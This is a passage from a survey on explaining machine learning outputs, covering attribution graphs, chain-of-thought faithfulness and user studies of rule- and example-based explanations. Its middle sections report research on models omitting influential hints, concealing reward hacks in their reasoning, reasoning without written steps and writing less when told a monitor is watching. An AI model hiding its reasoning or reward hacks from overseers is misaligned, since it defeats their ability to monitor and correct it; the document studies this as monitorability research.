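### Tracing steps inside a language model

Attribution graphs are closer to a decision-tree path because they describe intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presented the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic.

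A single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so listing the active neurons would explain little. The researchers instead train a second network to reproduce the output of part of each layer using up to 30 million units, of which only a few hundred are active at a time. Many of these units respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. For a given prompt, a program calculates how much each active unit contributes to later units and to the next word. It removes the units and connections that matter least, and the researchers group and label the rest.

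Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, units for Dallas activate units for Texas, which combine with units for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut that operates alongside the two-step reasoning.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas units, the Texas units became less active and the model's output changed to other state capitals. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the output was "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

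They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those. In a study of rhyming poems, they found units for the planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. They can't tell whether the model did no planning in the other half or their units failed to capture the plan, so a missing step in a graph doesn't prove that the model skipped it.

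On an 18-layer test model, the substitute network's most likely next word matched the original's for only 50% of a set of harder prompts. The program adds correction terms for each prompt that make the outputs match exactly, but these terms have no interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues stress that the two networks may still use different mechanisms to produce the same output. In one example, an alternative method showed Copenhagen and Denmark units repeatedly reinforcing each other across layers. Their preferred method hides this process by compressing it into one step. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they show which information moved between words but not why.

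They therefore measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. The rank correlation between one unit's predicted influence on another and the actual effect was 0.72. When they disturbed the substitute and the original in the same way, the results were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers, so long chains of steps in a graph deserve less trust than single links.

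Simplifying a graph to make it readable also makes it somewhat less accurate. One graph of how the model completed an acronym had 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that the units accounted for all the inputs to the important nodes. Cutting it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method available for other models, says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps.

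Attribution graphs can also contradict a model's written explanation of how it reached an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some units estimate the sum while others look up that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

### How often models mention a hint

That description came after the answer and could not have affected it. Many language models now generate written reasoning, or a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so it can affect the answer. It can still omit the factors that determined the answer or include steps that had no effect.

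Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is complete by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a cue, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, a complete explanation should mention the remark. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that in tests of this kind, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

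Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reported lower figures later that year in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints it used 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%, averaged over six kinds of hint. The rate seems to depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so testing only harmful hints would have made its explanations look almost always complete.

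These tests cover only one kind of omission, as Chua and Evans acknowledge. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model gave an answer from which steps it took. A decision tree's path shows both, but a language model can write down a valid calculation that it used and leave out the hint that made it prefer one result.

Researchers can test whether a model depends on its written steps by editing them. In experiments on Claude models described in *Lie to Me*, researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake, the model probably did not depend on that step. The results varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a model that depends on its text for one kind of question may not do so for another.

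Training can make written reasoning less informative. Chua and Evans found evidence that the reward models used to train chatbots lead to less faithful answers. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more direct evidence. Google analysed a small training run in which the scoring system could see the model's reasoning. It looked for reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The share of these hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with it became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. In a similar run where the scoring system could not see the reasoning, the frequency of these words stayed about the same.

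### Solving hard problems without writing the steps

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) made a good argument that written reasoning would remain informative for difficult tasks. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The paper concluded that long chains of reasoning must pass through the text, where people can check them.

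The argument still holds for long enough problems, but models can now do much more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, announced in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

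A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for the earlier models AISI tested. For a problem within this range, a model could write a derivation it didn't need, and the answer wouldn't show whether the model had used the derivation.

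AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test shows how well models can omit content when told to, and AISI has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use.

A model's awareness of a reader can also affect its written reasoning, whereas a path through a decision tree is the same whoever reads it. According to 凤凰网, Gemini 4 Argon wrote during one test that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told a monitor was watching. However, the METR research group found no evidence that OpenAI's agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

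OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, investigated what gives models the ability to reason without writing and to control what their written reasoning contains. Models reason better without writing when the original network predicts text more accurately, and some design changes also help. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve.

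draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning. The post also mentions press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times. If so, it can take more successive steps before it has to write anything, which weakens the assumption behind the 2025 argument. Better text prediction is also the main aim of the first stage of training, so developers can't easily avoid this side effect.

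### The methods compared

The table compares these methods with the decision-tree path and the nearest stored examples. It also includes activation neighbours and influence scores, which trace a network's output to its training examples.

| Method | What it reports | Did it take part in the computation? | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the classifier's own tree | The tests applied, in order, and the default labels | Yes | Repeating the tests by hand leads to another node |
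| Nearest cases in a memory-based learner | The stored cases that voted, and their distances | Yes | Recalculating the distances gives other cases, or the votes don't produce the label |
| Nearest cases by activations | Training cases that cause similar activity in the network | No, unless the model retrieves them in order to answer | The same cases appear after someone randomises the weights |
| Influence scores | The estimated effect of removing a training example | The examples did, during training; the scores did not | Retraining without the examples has a different effect |
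| Substitute tree | A path through a tree that imitates the network | No | The labels differ, or changing a tested feature affects the tree but not the network |
| LIME | Coefficients of a linear model fitted near the input | No | The linear model mispredicts the classifier's output for nearby inputs |
| SHAP | Each feature's share of the difference from the average output | No | Recalculating with the same reference cases and filling-in rule gives other scores |
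| Saliency map | The estimated importance of each pixel | No | The map stays the same when the weights are random, or altering the highlighted pixels has little effect |
| Attribution graph | Internal units and their effects on one another | Only approximately, since the units stand in for parts of the network | Suppressing or replacing the corresponding activity in the original model has a different effect |
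| Written reasoning | The text the model writes before its answer | The text did; the steps it describes may not have | The text omits a hint that changed the answer, or the answer survives changes to a supposedly essential step |

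## How people use paths and examples

An accurate explanation may still confuse readers or persuade them to accept a wrong answer. Researchers test for this by showing people a program's answers with different kinds of explanation and recording what the people think and do.

A 2003 experiment compared cases with rules as explanations for a program's predictions of whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. Participants saw details of a pub visit, such as its length and the number of drinks, and the program's prediction, along with a similar case, a rule or no explanation. They then rated how convincing the prediction was. *Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, calls the study a landmark and says the cases decisively outperformed the rules.

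This supports Leake's argument that real cases are persuasive. But a similar case can also make a wrong prediction convincing, and ratings of how convincing readers find an explanation don't show whether they can tell a wrong prediction from a right one.

### Four different outcomes

Researchers measure at least four outcomes in these experiments, and an explanation can improve one while harming another:

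- Satisfaction is whether people like the explanation, trust the program and feel that they understand it.
- Understanding is whether they can say which feature decided the answer, or predict the program's answer to a new input.
- Joint accuracy is how often the person decides correctly with the program's help.
- Reliance on wrong outputs is how often the person accepts the program's answer when it is wrong.

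Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better. The effects on measured understanding and on trust were mixed.

Joint accuracy can hide reliance on wrong outputs. Suppose there are two possible answers and the program is right for a share $p$ of the inputs. If a person accepts a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $w$ of its wrong ones, then

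$$\text{joint accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-w)$$

When the program is very accurate, $w$ has little effect on the total. The 1996 tagger labelled 96.4% of words correctly, so someone who accepted every label would also be right 96.4% of the time. An explanation that helped this person correct half of the tagger's mistakes would add only 1.8 percentage points, which a small experiment would probably miss.

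### Rules and examples for insulin doses

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed comparison of rules and examples. They asked people without diabetes to imagine having type 1 diabetes and to choose whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. A fictitious program advised them based on factors such as exercise, sleep and temperature.

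One group saw no explanation. Another saw a rule, for example that the program advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose if it were above 30. The third saw two past situations, one on a similar day when the same advice had proved right, and one on a different kind of day when different advice had proved right. The rule resembles the decisive step of a tree path, and the two situations resemble the nearest case with each label. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, so the experiment tests the two styles rather than any method of producing them.

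The first experiment measured understanding by having 45 participants work through 18 practice situations, then predict the program's advice in 30 new situations and choose which of three factors had decided it. Those who had seen rules were significantly better at choosing the factor, and the style of explanation accounted for 41% of the variation in these scores. Those who had seen examples did no better than those without explanations. Neither style significantly improved predictions of the advice.

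People who saw rules also felt they understood the program better than people who saw no explanations. But across all participants, this feeling barely correlated with how well they predicted the advice (−0.007), and its correlation with how well they identified the factor was weak and non-significant (0.19).

Even without explanations, people identified the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so they may have had little left to learn from the explanations. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the program's advice was too intuitive. Several participants also found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations. A rule about temperature doesn't help with a case that depends on alcohol. Examples are even less specific, because if one dose was right at 7 degrees and another at 31, the program could have switched doses at any temperature in between.

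The second experiment measured the decisions of another 45 people. The program was right only two thirds of the time, which they learned from feedback on 18 practice decisions before making 30 more. They followed its advice more often if they had seen either kind of explanation, and the style of explanation accounted for 36% of the variation. The effect was clear for examples but barely significant for rules, and the result for rules excludes one participant who had followed the advice only a third of the time. Neither the difference between rules and examples nor the effect of explanations on joint accuracy was significant.

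Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. They counted all the advice that people followed, without separating right from wrong, but simple arithmetic supports them. These invented results show why:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
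| With an explanation | 18 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 25 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

If people follow more advice but make the same number of correct decisions, half of the extra advice they accept must be wrong. In the experiment, joint accuracy rose slightly, so probably a little under half of the extra advice people accepted was wrong. But with only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

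### Predicting the AI's answer or making a decision

People's preferences can reverse when the task changes. In two online experiments, a simulated AI judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content was above a given percentage. One version explained its answer with four photographs of meals it had identified as similar. The other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Like a path, the list gives features from which the reader can work out the answer, though it has no sequence of tests.

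In the first experiment, participants used the explanations to predict the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Participants who preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the meal** | | |
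| Participants who preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who judged the meals themselves preferred and trusted the version with ingredients, although they were worse at correcting its mistakes. Joint accuracy over all the meals did not differ significantly, so measuring only preference and overall accuracy would have favoured the wrong version. A repeat of both experiments gave the same main results.

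The likely reason is effort. Participants found the ingredients more demanding to think about when they had to predict the AI's answer, a task that required them to study the explanation. When they judged the meal themselves, they could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, so a list of ingredients may have made the AI look competent without prompting anyone to check it. In a third study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay closer attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, much like the people in the prediction task.

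Explanations did help in the second experiment. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. Van der Waa and colleagues found no such gain, but their participants had already received feedback on when the program was wrong.

### When a similar case hides a mistake

Examples can help people spot the AI's mistakes. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who could recognise churros could see the error by comparing the photograph with the meals presented as similar, without knowing how the AI works. Even so, some of the people who thought aloud missed mismatches like this or decided that the pictures were similar enough.

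A close match can instead make a wrong classification seem more correct. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments, with 349 people in all, on a neural network paired with a twin system that supplied similar cases. People who saw the cases considered the network's wrong classifications more correct than people who didn't. Gates and colleagues describe a later study of 184 people by some of the same researchers, in which explanations again mainly affected how people thought about the errors.

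A resemblance that misleads a classifier can also mislead a reader. If a classifier labels a badly written 4 as a 9, its training data probably includes 9s that look very much like it. A search for similar cases will find one of those 9s, and the reader will see that the two images look alike. The example seems to confirm the label independently, even though it is the same evidence that caused the mistake.

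A similar case therefore helps readers catch an error only if they notice a relevant difference that the program missed or gave too little weight. That difference was obvious in the churros example, but there may not be one to notice in the case of the badly written 4.

People can consider an error "more correct" without accepting it. A developer who sees why the network confused a 4 with a 9 may find the mistake more understandable and still want to fix it. Ford and colleagues also found that people trusted the classifier less and found it less reasonable once more than about 4% of the classifications they saw were wrong.

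Even the features that match can mislead, because some shared values may be evidence against the prediction. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) discuss this problem in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*. For example, a program might predict that you are over the alcohol limit and show you someone who was over it after drinking as much as you and eating the same full meal. Food slows the absorption of alcohol, so the meal is a reason to think you might be under the limit, even though the match makes it look like support for the prediction.

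### Counterexamples and warnings

Seeing the nearest case with another label might encourage people to question a prediction. Gates and colleagues tested this on the drink-driving problem again, with 89 participants, mostly young people with a background in science or technology. Each participant saw 12 predictions and rated, on a five-point scale, how informative and convincing the explanations were and whether they would trust the program in future. Some explanations showed only the nearest case. Others added a table or text about its similarities, or the nearest case with the other label.

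The counterexample scored about 0.4 points lower for information and for convincingness, and 0.3 points lower for trust, than the nearest case and a table of similarities. These effects are modest, since the type of explanation accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in ratings. The table and the text were not rated significantly better than the nearest case alone.

A lower rating is not necessarily a bad result here, because about half of the predictions were wrong, roughly what guessing would produce. Nobody told the participants this, and on average they rated all four types of explanation favourably. Their ratings depended on whether the prediction was right, and ratings of convincingness and trust also depended on how similar the case was. Wrong predictions and poor matches seem to have lowered the scores, but Gates and colleagues say they can't be certain of the direction. They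 also didn't ask people to accept or reject the predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the counterexample helped anyone catch an error.

Gates and colleagues report that the evaluation of the bronchiolitis system described by Walsh and Cunningham tested counterexamples. The counterexamples had little effect overall, but people found them useful when they thought a recommendation was wrong. If most recommendations are right, a counterexample will usually seem like a distraction, and an average over all recommendations will barely show its value.

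Warnings have a similar problem. *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) evaluated explanations that included an estimate of the system's confidence and text about the features. Notes of caution when the system was uncertain seemed to damage users' confidence. A warning must sometimes lower confidence to be useful, though this is a drawback if the aim is to get people to use the system. A better measure would be whether confidence falls more for wrong predictions than for right ones.

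The same bronchiolitis evaluation gives mixed support for showing precedents near the class boundary. People preferred them for bronchiolitis but not for the other two problems, one of which was drink-driving. The experiment by Cummins and Bridge doesn't resolve this, because it compared ways of choosing boundary cases only with one another, not with the nearest neighbour.

### Why the studies conflict

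In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to decide whether to approve eight loan applications. The researchers compared decisions made without AI, with an AI's prediction alone, and with the prediction plus examples, rules, feature scores or a counterfactual.

The counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, the counterfactuals also led people to follow it more often and with less mental effort. Feature scores did not improve accuracy compared with the other kinds of AI help. A counterfactual also shows the loan applicant a change to make, such as asking for a smaller loan.

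High stated confidence also made people significantly more likely to follow the AI. Yet they ranked information about the AI, including its confidence, as less important to their decisions than the explanation or the application itself, so asking people what influenced them is a poor substitute for measuring it.

Cau and Spano also summarise earlier experiments whose results conflict with those on food. In a stock trading task, people relied on a confident but wrong AI more when it gave examples than when it gave rules or feature-based explanations. In an income prediction task, examples made people more accurate when the AI was right, while feature-based explanations tended to increase reliance on wrong predictions.

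The task may explain much of this. Most people can see whether two plates of food are alike, but few can judge whether last year's share prices are a good precedent for today's. People who can't check the comparison have to trust the program, and a high confidence score gives them another reason to do so. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this is a guess. If it is right, the tagger's examples would be most useful to people who can tell whether "ship" in *they ship the goods* works like "man" in *they man the boats*.

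If the guess is right, expertise should also matter. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) notes that very few studies have compared users with different levels of expertise. Its own experiment uses familiar handwritten digits and digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Someone who can't read Kannada can see that two symbols look alike, but not whether a small difference between them changes the number. Gates and colleagues expect counterexamples to be more useful to experts, who could use them to judge where the boundary between two labels lies. Expertise can also affect which style of explanation works best. Cau and Spano cite an experiment on predicting reoffending in which explanations that showed how much each feature contributed worked well for people with some knowledge of the subject.

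People may also want explanations for different reasons. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed 32 people without technical training cards with twelve forms of explanation, including similar examples, decision rules and decision trees. The paper distinguishes goals such as detecting bias, learning from the AI and resolving a disagreement with it. For example, a house seller may want to learn how to raise the price, while an estate agent may want to know why the AI's valuation differs from their own. A single satisfaction score for both would not show how well an explanation served each purpose.

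When people see the AI's answer may matter more than the style of explanation. Green and Chen found that people who made a preliminary decision before seeing the answer made more accurate final decisions than people who saw it first. A program that explains by examples could ask for the reader's own label before showing the neighbours. It could also show the explanation without a recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina found that this helped people learn about nutrition, especially those who enjoy thinking hard. Cau and Spano found no difference in accuracy between people who do and don't enjoy thinking hard, perhaps because the loan applications in their study are harder to judge.

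### How long a rule can be

A path's length can affect how people use it. Van der Waa and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied too much on the system when a rule had too many factors, and relied on themselves when it had too few. A reader who gives up on a path with 40 tests may accept its label because the program seems to have been thorough. This risk is a stronger reason to remove unnecessary tests than saving the reader's time. But shortening every explanation as far as possible would also be a mistake, because a single condition may look too simple to trust even when it is enough to determine the label.

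The wording of a rule matters as well as the number of conditions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes six experiments that varied the complexity of rules about an imaginary alien, for instance by repeating terms. In one rule, "snowing or humid and weekend" implies that the alien prefers certain foods, which leaves it unclear whether snow is enough on a weekday. An ordinary tree path avoids this ambiguity because it joins all its tests with "and". A path can still contain "or" if the tree groups several values on one branch, and a TREPAN test such as "at least two of these three conditions" requires the reader to count how many conditions hold.

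When the rules are about aliens, nobody can guess the answer from experience, as people apparently did with the insulin doses. But using aliens may make long rules seem harder than they are for experts, because a doctor can take in five familiar symptoms as one pattern, while a participant has to remember five arbitrary facts about an alien.

Van der Waa and colleagues summarise research by Lim and colleagues in which rules helped people understand a system's behaviour, especially when the rules explained why the system did something rather than why it didn't do something else. Van der Waa and colleagues also mention two studies of spam filters with seemingly opposite results. Users in one study preferred a filter that worked from examples to one that worked from rules, while users in the other preferred explanations in the form of rules. A filter could satisfy both preferences by classifying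 from stored cases and explaining with a path, though the path would explain the classification only after the fact.
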